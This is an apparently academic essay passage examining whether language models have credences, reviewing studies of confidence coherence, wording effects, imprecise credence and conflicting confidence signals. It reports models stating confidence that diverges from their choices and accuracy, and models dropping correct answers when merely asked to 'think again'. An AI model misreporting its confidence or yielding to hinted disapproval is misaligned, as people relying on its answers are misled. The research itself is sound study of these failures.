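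Incoherent reports can therefore come from coherent credences. The experiment doesn't show that they did, because Zhu and Griffiths found that a rival theory based on random noise also fitted the responses. A model that answered 0.5 to everything would err in the same direction too. Nor can a pull towards 0.5 explain every kind of incoherence. If a model reports $0.8\theta + 0.1$ for each credence $\theta$, its reports for a claim and its denial still sum to 1, so coherent credences could not produce average reports of 0.8 and 0.4 in this way.

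### Testing three signals for coherence

Matta and colleagues tested three confidence signals for calibration and coherence. Their main model was Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They used 1,500 factual questions to measure how well calibrated each signal was and how well it separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Signal | Calibration error | Separation of right from wrong (0.5 is chance) |
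|---|---|---|
| Sampling agreement | 0.251 | 0.825 |
| Stated confidence | 0.778 | 0.559 |
| Token probability of "True" | 0.700 | 0.596 |

Sampling agreement was by far the best on both measures, though an error of 0.251 is still large. The other two signals were nearly always close to their extremes. For each question, the researchers also added up the model's confidence in all the different answers it had given over 16 runs. Stated confidence missed the correct total of 1 by 5.1 on average, and the probability of "True" missed it by 4.1. A total of 6 could mean that the model gave six rival answers and was certain of each. Sampling agreement always adds up to 1 because it is a set of shares, so passing this test is not evidence of coherence.

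Another test used two-step questions, such as "In which country was the director of this film born?" The second step might be "In which country was Keller born?" Matta and colleagues reason that anyone who can answer the full question can also answer the second step, so confidence in the full answer should never be higher than confidence in the second step. When confidence was measured by sampling agreement, it was higher for the full answer on 31% of questions. With stated confidence, this happened only 4.9% of the time, but they think that is because stated confidence was near 1 for almost everything, which leaves little room for a difference.

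The 31% figure probably overstates the incoherence. Suppose the model gives a probability near 1 to both "Moreau directed the film" and "Moreau was born in France". It will then give a high probability to "the director was born in France". If it has little information about Keller, it will give a lower probability to "Keller was born in France". These probabilities reflect a mistake about who directed the film, but they are coherent. The test is valid only where the model already gives a probability near 1 to "Keller directed the film", in which case its probabilities for the two birthplace claims should be nearly equal.

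Chance also produces some violations. If the true agreement were 0.8 for both questions, samples of 16 answers to each would show higher agreement on the full question about 41% of the time. Matta and colleagues report that many of the drops in confidence were substantial, so chance probably doesn't explain all of them. Counting only large drops, on questions whose first step the model reliably gets right, would be more convincing.

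In smaller tests on 200 questions per task, calibration and coherence did not always improve together. Telling LLaMA-3-8B to think step by step lowered its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212. It also reduced the average gap between the model's confidence in two-step answers and the product of its confidence in the steps, from 0.244 to 0.144. A version of Llama 3.1 70B with additional training on human preferences had a slightly lower calibration error than the original, but its gap was 15% larger.

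### Changing credences in response to evidence

Credences should also change coherently as someone learns more. Someone who learns that Arthur Green studied architecture should become more confident that he is an architect. To test this, Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, generated 204 million tokens of simple statements about people and places in an artificial world, where some facts made others more likely. They trained a small language model from scratch on these statements, and could then calculate what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would believe after reading the same text.

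Suppose 60% of one school's former students are architects, compared with 5% of another's, and the text makes it 90% likely that Green attended the second school. The reasoner's credence that he is an architect is 0.105. If new evidence makes it 95% likely that he attended the first, that credence should rise to about 0.57. Hase and colleagues gave the language model such a fact by editing, which means adjusting its parameters until it produces the new statement. They then compared its other probabilities with the reasoner's.

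Hofweber and colleagues, some of whom worked on both papers, say that the model's probabilities tracked how inconsistent its training text was, but fell far short of the Bayesian standard after editing. The second result may reflect the editing method more than the model. As Hase and colleagues note, ordinary training uses a fixed body of text and never requires a model to revise its beliefs, so a few more steps of the same training may not trigger any ability it has to do so. Similarly, if a surgeon altered someone's brain to make her say that Green studied architecture, she might not revise her other opinions.

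Putting the evidence in the prompt avoids this difficulty. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with different kinds of supporting text. GPT-4o's average stated confidence on science questions was 0.925 without any text and 0.986 with a passage that supported the right answer, as Bayesian updating requires. It fell to 0.875 with a passage that conflicted with the right answer, but across all the models and signals the effect of conflicting passages wasn't statistically significant. Irrelevant passages lowered GPT-4o's confidence to 0.861, though they should have made no difference. Passages from a different field affected the models less than irrelevant passages from the same one.

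Bayes' theorem relates the probabilities of a single claim before and after new evidence, but Kim and colleagues measured the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave. In one of their examples, a misleading passage makes the model switch its answer from mitochondria to chloroplasts, which it gives with a confidence of 0.8. That figure doesn't show how far its credence in mitochondria fell. A better test would ask about mitochondria before and after the passage. Kim and colleagues say their results don't settle whether language models have beliefs.

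Other studies find that models change some beliefs too little and others too much. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain compared Llama 3.1 70B's judgments about an opponent's poker hand with two ideal calculations, only one of which took account of how the opponent had played. The judgments were slightly closer to the calculation that ignored it. *AGM-Bench* tested how seven models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, revise sets of beliefs. The models usually accepted new information and remained consistent, but they gave up beliefs that the information didn't affect. After several revisions, they often kept claims they should have dropped.

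### What incoherence can mean

An incoherent set of numbers might mean that a model has no credences, that it has irrational ones, or that the experimenter has failed to measure them.

The first conclusion depends on a theory that makes coherence part of what a credence is. Savage's theory does this if applied strictly, but it then implies that many people have no credences. Less strict theories allow some incoherence as long as a pattern remains. If a model's confidence in Keller changed unpredictably with every new question, and none of the values explained anything else it did, we would have little reason to attribute a credence to it.

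Irrational credences should produce a different pattern. If a model really had a credence of 0.8 that Keller directed the film and 0.4 that he did not, its credences would sum to more than 1 however they were measured. For example, it would state these figures and also accept bets at the matching prices. The excess should also appear when both claims come up in a single conversation.

If the measurement is at fault, a better method should reduce the incoherence. Matta and colleagues accept that a violation found through sampling could arise because the model's credences are incoherent or because the frequencies of its answers don't match its credences. To tell which, they propose checking whether a signal stays the same when the question is reworded. If it does and is still incoherent, they attribute the incoherence to the model's beliefs. Sampling agreement failed that check, so the 31%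 can't be attributed to the model's beliefs on this basis.

The totals of about 6 for stated confidence also don't establish that the model had irrational credences. In each run, the model reasoned afresh to one of the rival answers and then rated that answer in the same conversation. A person might likewise be persuaded of six different theories on six different days. An experimenter could instead put all six answers into one prompt and ask for the probability of each. If the model still gave each one a probability near 1, differences between conversations could not explain why the total exceeded 1.

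## When rephrasing the question changes the confidence

Suppose an experimenter asks a language model about one claim in three ways. Each time, she divides the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". She gets 0.62 for "Did Keller direct the film?", 0.80 for "Is it true that Keller directed the film?" and 0.91 for "Was Keller the film's director?" Irrational credences could explain incoherence between different claims, but these three questions are about the same claim. A person with a settled credence of 0.8 would be 80% confident however the question was worded.

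### How far the wording moves confidence

These figures are illustrations, but researchers have measured real shifts. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 judge their own answers to 99 trivia questions. Keeping the answers fixed, they asked for the probability that each answer was true, the probability that it was correct on a scale from 0 to 100, and the probability that it was *incorrect*, which they subtracted from 1. Changing the request moved the models' confidence by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and between 4% and 9% of the scores moved by at least 0.2. DeepSeek ran at temperature 0, which removes nearly all random variation, so its shifts probably came from the wording. Sonnet's shifts may include some random variation, because the researchers couldn't set its temperature.

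Matta and colleagues worded the question itself in two ways for each of 1,500 facts and found that sampling agreement differed by 0.163 on average between the two phrasings. Chance could explain much of this, because they drew only 16 answers per phrasing. If the true agreement were 0.8 for both phrasings, two samples of 16 answers would still differ by about 0.11 on average. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models gave more distinct answers as the number of paraphrases rose to five, but a running count of distinct answers can never fall.

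In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested 10 confidence measures on 11 models. They kept each question the same and changed only the instruction, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". On two of their question sets, the confidence scores for the same answer had an average standard deviation of only 0.01 to 0.11 across instructions.

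However, a signal can stay steady under rewording because it responds little to any change. Stated confidence hardly changed with the instruction, but it also changed very little when the model gave an answer with a different meaning. On science questions, Azaria and Mitchell's truth probe changed more than the other signals when the answer changed, but also when the wording did. Steadiness under rewording is therefore evidence of a credence only if the signal also changes when the claim changes.

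Some wording effects may occur because the model misunderstands the question. Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o for fair betting odds on its own answers. It gave even odds 55% of the time when the prompt explained the bet, and 81% of the time when a shorter prompt just asked for the odds. They suspect it misunderstood the question, since it rarely changed its answers afterwards.

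### Why no wording is privileged

Keeling and Street argue that any rule for turning output probabilities into credences must choose arbitrarily among equivalent prompts. They are willing to treat the training temperature as a natural standard, but no phrasing has a similar status because training text contains questions in many forms. Hofweber and colleagues always ask "Is it the case that $p$?", which makes results comparable but doesn't show that this question measures credence better than other phrasings.

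The experimenter could average over wordings, which gives 0.78 for Keller. Adding two wordings that each gave 0.95 would raise the average to 0.85, so the result depends on which wordings she thinks of. Keeling and Street consider such pooling and reply that it would need its own explanation of why the pooled figure should reflect a credence.

The wordings are also probably not fully equivalent. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that paraphrases rarely mean exactly the same thing, so we shouldn't expect a model to give them equal probabilities. That argument is about the probabilities of the paraphrases themselves, but it extends to questions. "Is it true that Keller directed the film?" suggests that somebody has doubted the claim. If people tend to phrase questions this way when the claim is false, the phrasing is weak evidence against the claim, and a small drop in confidence would be reasonable.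 An experimenter can remove this evidence by telling the model that a program picked the wording at random, in which case a rational reader should ignore the phrasing.

### Four descriptions of the same spread

At least four accounts fit the figures of 0.62, 0.80 and 0.91. They predict different results when the experimenter also offers the model tickets that pay $1 if Keller directed the film, and describes the tickets in each of the three wordings.

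| Description | What the model has | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement noise | One credence, perhaps 0.78, which each wording measures with some error | The average over many wordings predicts its choices better than the figure for the wording in use |
| Imprecise credence | One state that covers the range from 0.62 to 0.91 | Under every wording, it buys below 62 cents, sells above 91, and does neither in between |
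| No fact about the credence | No degree of belief in the claim | No average, range or single figure predicts anything else it does |
| Fragmented belief | Different credences in different contexts | The figure for each wording predicts its choices under that wording but not under the others |

In 1982, David Lewis gave an example of fragmented belief. He had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He acted on different beliefs in different situations, so the conflict never came up. A fragmented model would not pay 75 cents for a ticket on "Did Keller direct the film?" but would buy it under the other two wordings.

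Such a result would still need careful interpretation, because a phrase that makes "Yes" more likely might also make "I accept" more likely. The result would be more convincing if the wording also affected a choice that isn't yes-or-no, such as which facts the model looks up.

Some evidence suggests that these changes in confidence are noise. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes a test on right and wrong answers to 817 questions, in which the answers were reworded by adding openings such as "To be precise". In the part of Qwen2-7B's hidden states that best separated right answers from wrong ones, the variance between right and wrong answers was about 17 times the variance among rewordings of the same answer. This looks like a single signal with small disturbances. But the researchers selected that part because it separated right from wrong, and the added openings left the original words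 of each answer unchanged.

*Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that models gave the top confidence score of 99 to more problems in other contexts than in the baseline context, even though the problems were the same. Random error around a single credence wouldn't consistently raise scores, but a measurement with a constant upward bias in some contexts would. The result therefore favours fragmented belief only if the models' choices shift along with their scores.

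### Sets of probability functions

Philosophers developed the idea of imprecise credence for people whose evidence doesn't support any exact number. Isaac Levi, in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980), and later James Joyce represent such a person's state by a set of probability functions. Each function is coherent, so the values it gives a claim and its denial sum to 1. If the values for "Keller directed the film" run from 0.62 to 0.91, the values for its denial run from 0.09 to 0.38. The person is more confident of one claim than of another only if every function gives the first a higher probability.

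Levi used "imprecise" for an exact credence that someone has measured roughly, and "indeterminate" for a state that has no exact value. The first two rows of the table differ in this way. Most later writers use "imprecise" for the state Levi called "indeterminate".

Sparse evidence is one motivation. Suppose someone knows nothing about a coin's bias. If she treats every bias as equally likely, her credence in heads is 0.5, and her credence that two tosses will both land heads is 1/3. If she instead thinks the coin is equally likely to have a 90% or a 10% chance of heads, her credence in heads is still 0.5, but her credence in two heads is 0.41. Her evidence favours neither 1/3 nor 0.41. Joyce argues that any single probability function would commit her to definite opinions that she has no grounds for. Conflicting evidence can create the same problem. If one good archive makes Keller 60% likely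 and an equally good one makes him 90% likely, she may have no reason to choose any particular number in between.

Roger White raised an objection in 2010. Suppose someone's credence that a film was shot in Lisbon ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. A friend who knows the truth takes a fair coin and covers its faces with the labels "Lisbon" and "not Lisbon", putting the true one on the heads side. He tosses the coin, and it lands with "Lisbon" showing. It has therefore landed heads if and only if the film was shot in Lisbon. For a function that gives Lisbon a probability of $x$,

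$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{"Lisbon" shows}) = \frac{\tfrac12 x}{\tfrac12 x + \tfrac12(1-x)} = x$$

Before the toss, every function gave heads a probability of 0.5. Once she sees the coin, their values range from 0.1 to 0.9, as they would if it showed "not Lisbon". Philosophers call this widening dilation. White finds it absurd that someone could know beforehand that looking at a fair coin will leave her without a precise opinion about how it landed.

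Joyce replies that the person who looks at the coin has learned something relevant, because she now knows that heads and Lisbon are either both true or both false. If she had a precise credence of 0.3 in Lisbon, she would also have to move her credence in heads, from 0.5 to 0.3. So we should expect a vague credence in Lisbon to make her credence in heads vague too. The reply still leaves the odd practical result that she might prefer to bet on the coin without looking at it.

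Adam Elga's objection, also from 2010, concerns decisions. The same person gets two bets, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if the film was shot in Lisbon and wins $15 if it wasn't. Bet B wins $15 if it was and loses $10 if it wasn't. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit. But the expected value of each bet runs from −$7.50 to $12.50 across her set of functions, so a rule that allows either choice when the functions disagree would let her refuse both. Anyone with a single credence that the film was shot in Lisbon would take at least one bet, because A is worthwhile if that credence is below 0.6 and B is worthwhile if it is above 0.4.

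Defenders of imprecise credence can apply the rule to the whole sequence of bets. Every probability function in the person's set ranks taking both bets above refusing both, so the rule forbids a plan to refuse both. Elga replies that she would then have to accept B merely because she had refused A, even though refusing A doesn't change what B pays. This dispute is about how a rational person should act, so it doesn't show that imprecise credences are impossible, just as a Dutch book doesn't show that nobody has incoherent ones.

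### Whether wording is the right source

The spread for Keller, from 0.62 to 0.91, comes from rewording the question, which doesn't change the evidence on who directed the film. It looks like an imprecise credence, but the range of an imprecise credence is supposed to reflect what the evidence leaves open. A person with an imprecise credence also has the whole range at once, however the question is worded. The model in the example gives one figure per wording, and nothing in its response to the third question corresponds to 0.62.

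An experimenter could test whether sparse evidence causes the spread in prices by giving the model evidence that supports an exact number. She could tell it that the studio chose the director by drawing one of 20 lots, 14 of them with Keller's name, and then ask it to price a ticket on Keller in each wording. If sparse evidence was the cause, every price should now be near 70 cents. Prices that still spread over 30 cents would rule that explanation out. A reliable list of credits would make a weaker test, because confidence close to 1 leaves little room for prices to vary.

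Different wordings of a question could draw on different evidence. "Was Keller the film's director?" might resemble the text of film catalogues, and "Is it true that Keller directed the film?" the text of fan forums. If the catalogues and forums disagreed, and each wording drew on what the model had learned from one of them, the spread in confidence would come from conflicting evidence. But a model that used only one source at a time would have fragmented beliefs, rather than an imprecise credence that took account of both.

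### Credal language models

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, build sets of probability functions on purpose. Their method has four steps:

1. Train five adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to one unchanged network. All five learn from the same data, but with different learning rates, sizes, resamplings of the data and points of attachment.
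2. Record the probability that each adapter gives to each possible answer. The set consists of the five distributions and all their weighted averages.
3. Take the lowest and highest probability of each answer as its lower and upper bounds.
4. Discard every answer whose upper bound is below another answer's lower bound. If one answer remains, give it. Otherwise, return all that remain.

Suppose the adapters give Keller a probability between 0.62 and 0.91, and Moreau between 0.05 and 0.30. Keller's lower bound is above Moreau's upper bound, so the system answers "Keller". If a single adapter gave Keller 0.40 and Moreau 0.45, the system would return both names. For open-ended questions, the method also uses the adapters to identify answers with the same meaning, and it adds the probability of any unexplored answers to every upper bound.

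On multiple-choice questions, the system settled on one answer for 73% to 91% of questions and was right on 89% to 98% of those. On questions about a passage of text, it settled on an answer for 31% to 48% of questions when given the correct passage, and for 4% to 8% when given a wrong one. It did not need a hand-set threshold for this.

The sets don't measure the original model's state. The original network has one distribution over answers, and the range comes from continuing its training in five different ways. A sixth adapter could widen the range but not narrow it, and the original network would stay the same. The adapters may also disagree about Keller without any one of them spreading its probability across several answers. Manchingal and colleagues describe the set as "only as wide as the ensemble", and note that all five adapters can share an error inherited from the network.

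The five adapters and the rule together are a better candidate for imprecise credence. The combined system answers or holds back depending on the whole range, and the range partly reflects what the training data leave open, which is the kind of source of imprecision Levi and Joyce had in mind. On an interpretationist view, that might be enough to attribute an imprecise credence to the system.

### Confidence and resilience

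Someone can have a precise credence that new evidence would easily change. Take a coin that she knows to be fair and another whose bias she knows nothing about, and suppose she treats every bias of the unknown coin as equally likely. Her credence in heads is 0.5 for both. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, her credence that the unknown coin will land heads next is

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 that a coin she knows is fair will land heads, and the same credence for a second coin whose possible biases she considers equally likely. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, her credence for the second coin rises to 11/12, or about 0.92, while her credence for the fair coin stays at 0.5. Brian Skyrms called this resistance to change *resilience*. A low-resilience credence should change when evidence arrives, but rewording the question should change neither credence.

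Pawitan and Holmes asked models to reconsider their answers to 187 questions about causes. When the prompt was "Please think again carefully", GPT-4o kept 83% of its answers, GPT-4 Turbo 39% and Mistral Large 2 only 13%. In another version, the researchers first asked for a confidence score and then told the models that they always ask models to double-check. The share of answers kept rose to 98%, 65% and 98%, respectively.

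Neither request contains evidence about the causes in question, though "think again" may suggest that the answer was wrong. On a set of logic problems, GPT-4 Turbo changed 98% of its wrong answers after such a request, but also 83% of its right ones. The test therefore mainly measures how a model reacts to a hint of disapproval. Pawitan and Holmes conclude that the models have no "internally coherent sense of confidence". This conclusion is too strong, because in their own data the models were more likely to keep answers with high token probabilities, and the answers they kept were generally more accurate.

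Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, start from Hannes Leitgeb's theory that a belief is stable if it stays probable given anything else the person doesn't disbelieve. They give an example of a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but hasn't ruled out that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is more fragile. They define the stability of a belief $P$ as

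$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of claims } x \text{ for which } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of claims } x}$$

where $x$ ranges over the other claims in a set that the model doesn't disbelieve. A probe sorts the claims into true, false and neither, and the threshold $t$ is the lowest probability of truth among those it classes as true. To estimate $\Pr(P \mid x)$, they run the sentence "Given $x$, $P$" through the model and apply a probe to its hidden states. If $P$ stays above the threshold for 176 of 200 claims, its stability is 0.88.

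Across 12 models, average stability was typically 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medical uses of drugs. A belief's probability typically explained less than half of the variation in its stability. Dies and colleagues then paired beliefs of similar probability but different stability and had a user object three times. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's confidence in the less stable beliefs changed more on average. The differences were small, and only 11 were clearly above zero. They also caution that the probe's probabilities estimate how far the model supports a claim and are not direct observations of a credence.

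Most of the claims in the city test concern other cities. Learning that Surat is in India should not change confidence that Oslo is in Norway, so a coherent believer's stability would be close to 1 even if relevant evidence could easily shift her credences. A lower score may therefore reflect the same sensitivity to surrounding words that changes the figures for Keller. A measure closer to resilience would use only claims that bear on the belief, such as a report of a map that places Oslo in Sweden, and compare the model's change in confidence with the change the evidence warrants.

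## Which signal counts when they disagree

An experimenter asks a language model whether Keller directed a certain film. "Yes" gets 0.55 of the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". When she asks how confident it is that he did, the model outputs 95%. A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones scores "Keller directed the film" at 0.40. She then tells the model to name the director only if its confidence is above 0.75, and it declines.

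If the model follows that instruction, its credence in Keller is at most 0.75, which fits the 0.55 and the 0.40 but not the 95%. We can't just go with the majority, though, because a single cause, such as an unfamiliar name in the question, could have lowered the first two numbers and also made the model decline. Those two numbers also have different implications, since Keller is more likely than not to be the director at 0.55 but not at 0.40.

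### How far apart the signals are

Gaps of this size are common when small models answer hard questions. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, an audit from May 2026, tested Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-4-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. The models answered 16% to 29% of the questions correctly. Their mean stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above their mean token confidence, and 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal didn't remove the gap. On four easier sets of questions, neither signal was consistently better calibrated.

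Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with choices in five Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters. They asked the models to state their confidence from 0 to 100. Separately, they let the models either answer, for 1 point if right and −2 if wrong, or pass for 0. Answering has a positive expected score when the credence is above 2/3, and at a credence of 0.9 the expected score is 0.7 points. The models stated a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, yet they passed in 26.8% of those.

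The same models' stated confidence correlated at only 0.086 with a probe's readings, partly because most of the stated figures were close together and because the probe predicted whether sampled answers would disagree, not whether an answer was true. When the researchers rescaled both signals to match accuracy, separately for each model and question set, the correlation rose to 0.83. They attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty between the question sets, so it isn't evidence of a shared credence.

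### When the measurement picks the winner

Researchers often ask whether stated confidence or token probability is the better signal. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found that which one does better can depend on the text that precedes the answer when its token probability is measured. They tested five models on four sets of questions. For each question, they kept the model's answer, its stated confidence and the grading fixed, and measured the probability of that answer after different preceding text.

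| Where they read the token probability | Mean token score | Token score's ranking of right above wrong | Stated confidence's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the bare question | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.702 |
| After the prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.702 |

Stated confidence ranks the answers better in the first row, and token probability ranks them better in the second. The better signal clearly changed in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Most of the shift came from changing the instruction. One likely reason is that a chatbot given a bare question tends to open with a full sentence, so a one-word answer has a low probability as the start of its reply, even if the full sentence would give the same answer.

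How researchers process the probabilities also matters. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reports that Mistral-7B's calibration error on one task was 0.891 with the raw probability of its chosen label, and 0.066 when that probability was divided by the total for all valid labels.

### Separate directions inside the network

A probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and moving a hidden state along that direction raises the probe's output. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for two such directions in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and the other predicted the confidence it would state. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine similarity between them was below 0.04 at every layer, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means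 a right angle.

They conclude that the model represents its likelihood of being correct separately from the confidence it states. The angle between the two probes' directions is weak evidence for this on its own. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are usually almost perpendicular. Perpendicular probes can also give matching readings, for example if each reads a different number in the hidden state and the two numbers always rise and fall together.

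The relation also changed with the prompt. With a different method for finding the directions, Miao and Ungar measured a similarity of up to +0.26 when they asked the model only for its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when they also asked it to solve the problem. They call this "reasoning contamination". But they took the hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had done any reasoning, so the instruction to do both tasks must have been enough to cause the change.

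Their intervention is better evidence that a separate state controls the confidence the model expresses. Pushing the hidden states along a direction for stated confidence moved Mistral-7B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 65% down to 23% or up to 99%. They didn't push along the accuracy direction, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses the information that the accuracy probe detects.

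### Seven rules for one case

Each theory of credence suggests a rule for choosing among conflicting signals, and two further rules reject the choice.

| Rule | Credence that Keller directed the film |
|---|---|
| The output distribution decides | 0.55 |
| The considered report decides | 0.95, unless the model revises it on reflection |
| The internal state that causes answers decides | 0.40 if the model uses what the probe reads, otherwise unknown |
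| Choices decide | At most 0.75 |
| The best overall interpretation decides | Perhaps between 0.5 and 0.75 |
| Several credence-like states exist, none privileged | A high value for talk, a lower one for choices |
| There is no credence to find | None |

**The output distribution.** Everything a model writes is drawn from its output distribution, including its choices and its statements about confidence. The distribution also gives a figure for any claim without a probe or a points scheme. A credence of 0.55 explains why the model declined at 0.75, and someone who takes the distribution as the measure of belief can treat the 95% as a habit of speech and the 0.40 as the experimenter's forecast. They will find it harder to justify using the distribution after "Did Keller direct the film?" instead of the one after "How confident are you?", where "95%" may be the most probable reply. They must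 also choose between raw and rescaled probabilities. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* had to divide GPT-4o's logits by 4.1 to make its confidence match its accuracy. With two options, that turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.75 and 0.55 into 0.51.

One rule is to go by the model's considered report. We usually find out what someone thinks by asking her and giving her time to reflect, so that her reply can draw on everything relevant, including her own hesitation. A number produced straight after a short question hardly counts as considered, so a fair use of the rule would point out to the model that it declined to answer and ask it to reconsider. If it still said 95%, a defender of the rule would have to blame the refusal on excessive caution or a misapplied threshold. Models can misapply thresholds. In the abstention experiments, Gemma 3 27B hardly responded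 to them until the researchers reworded the instruction, although its mistake was to answer too often rather than refuse too often.

Training may also make reports more informative. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that calibration training in Llama-3-8B mainly changed how the late layers turn hidden states into stated confidence. This fits the idea that a report can express uncertainty that was already there. Unreflective reports are much less informative. When Kim and Kang gave models answers to rate, the standard form of a correct answer received 0.114 more confidence than another accepted form, but only 0.056 more than a plausible wrong answer.

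**The internal state.** If a credence causes the model's words and choices, the state that produces them is a better candidate for the credence than they are. This favours the probe's 0.40 only if the model uses the information the probe detects. If an experimenter changed the hidden state so that the reading rose to 0.80, and the model then answered at the 0.75 threshold and said "Yes" more often, that would be strong evidence for the probe. A defender of the probe would still have to explain why "Yes" was more probable than "No" at 0.40, and would probably attribute the 95% to a separate cause, like the one Miao and Ungar manipulated.

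**Choices.** On this rule, a decision to answer counts for more than a stated "95%", because answering risks a penalty and stating a number doesn't, at least for someone who cares about the points. A single refusal sets only an upper limit on the model's credence, but the experimenter can lower the threshold in steps. If the model follows the instruction, it should answer at 0.5 and decline at 0.6 when its credence is 0.55, and decline at both when its credence is 0.40. The experimenter must also check that it isn't declining for some other reason. If it declines at a threshold of 0.1, or on an easy question such as who directed Fight Club, its refusal shows little about its credence regarding Keller.

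One rule is to choose the interpretation that best fits all four responses and everything else the model does, allowing that some of it is error. The simplest reading is that the model thinks Keller is slightly more likely than not to have directed the film, and habitually overstates its confidence. A rival reading is that it is 95% sure and too cautious. Further behaviour could decide between them, such as whether the model looks up the director before adding the film to a list of Keller's work. The rule's weakness is that it sets no clear limit on how much behaviour an interpreter may dismiss as error.

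Perhaps the signals reflect different states, one that guides what the model says about its confidence and another that guides whether it answers. Then the signals could disagree without any of them being mistaken. But someone who takes this view has to explain why both states count as degrees of belief in the same claim. A state that affected only the number after "Confidence:" would just be a mechanism for producing numbers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* provides some evidence of a wider role, since it found that stated confidence helped predict abstention independently of output probability. However, the paper interprets both figures as imperfect measures of one richer state.

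A sceptic who thinks the model has no credence can explain each number separately. Keller's name often appears near the film's title, people often say they are 95% sure, the probe detects an obscure name, and training taught the model to decline questions about obscure people. If these explanations are complete, then, as Keeling and Street warn, statements about the model's credence are false because they presuppose something that doesn't exist. But the sceptic must also explain why Smolin and Wilder could predict the strongest models' choices across many wordings from a single number, since four unrelated mechanisms would match so well only by luck or because training had coordinated them.

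### A person whose words and bets conflict

Suppose a woman says she is 95% sure that her train leaves at nine, but she won't pay 75 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it does. She may dislike gambling, she may have said 95% to sound helpful, or the offer may have made her think harder. We don't conclude that she has no degree of belief about the train, and someone who thinks models have credences can fairly ask us not to draw that conclusion about a model whose signals disagree.

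But we have independent reasons to think that she has such a belief, because it affects when she sets her alarm and leaves the house. Whether a language model has such a belief is the point in dispute. She also remembers her statement when the bet comes up, so she can notice the conflict and resolve it. The model can't do this if its statement and its refusal come from separate conversations, as they may. The experimenter can remove this difference by putting both questions in one conversation.

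Developers can train the confidence a model states almost directly. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 4B gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of 1,000 trivia questions. After training on 2,000 examples, it gave 5% on 494 of the questions and 95% on 498. If a person's reports changed that much, we would assume she had changed her mind about hundreds of facts, but the model may simply have learned when to output "5%".

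### Why accuracy can't decide

A signal can be the best predictor of whether the model is right without being the model's credence. Suppose that 40% of claims with the same readings as the one about Keller are true. The probe is then the most accurate signal, but we would also expect this if the model's credence were 0.55 or 0.95 and the model were overconfident. If the most accurate signal were the credence by definition, a model could hardly ever be overconfident. And if a researcher later trained a better probe that gave 0.35, we would have to say that the model's credence had been 0.35 all along.

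In an extreme case from the Gemma experiment, the number of correct answers among ten samples predicted whether the model's answer was right with a nearly perfect score of 0.999. Nobody would call that count the model's own view, because computing it requires an answer key.

Ghosh and colleagues compared sampling agreement, a probe and stated confidence on 842 questions, after rescaling all three. Sampling agreement had the lowest Brier penalty, at 0.147, compared with 0.152 for the probe and 0.171 for stated confidence. Giving every answer the models' overall accuracy of 28% would have scored about 0.202. Theories of credence give us the least reason to accept sampling agreement, the most accurate signal here, because someone who always gives her best guess will agree with herself however unsure she is.

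Studies often infer what a model knows from a probe's accuracy without this step. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, and infers that the model has confidence-related information it doesn't fully express. Miao and Ungar go further and say that the model "knows" when it is likely to be wrong. They used their accuracy probe to set a target for each question, then steered the stated confidence towards it, which reduced Mistral-7B's calibration error from 35.1 percentage points to 3.3. The steered confidence figures are far more useful to a reader, but they are more faithful to the model only if the probe was reading the model's own estimate.

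Accuracy still matters as a check. If a signal were no better than chance on questions the model answers well and consistently, it would be a poor candidate for credence.

### Overconfident or dishonest

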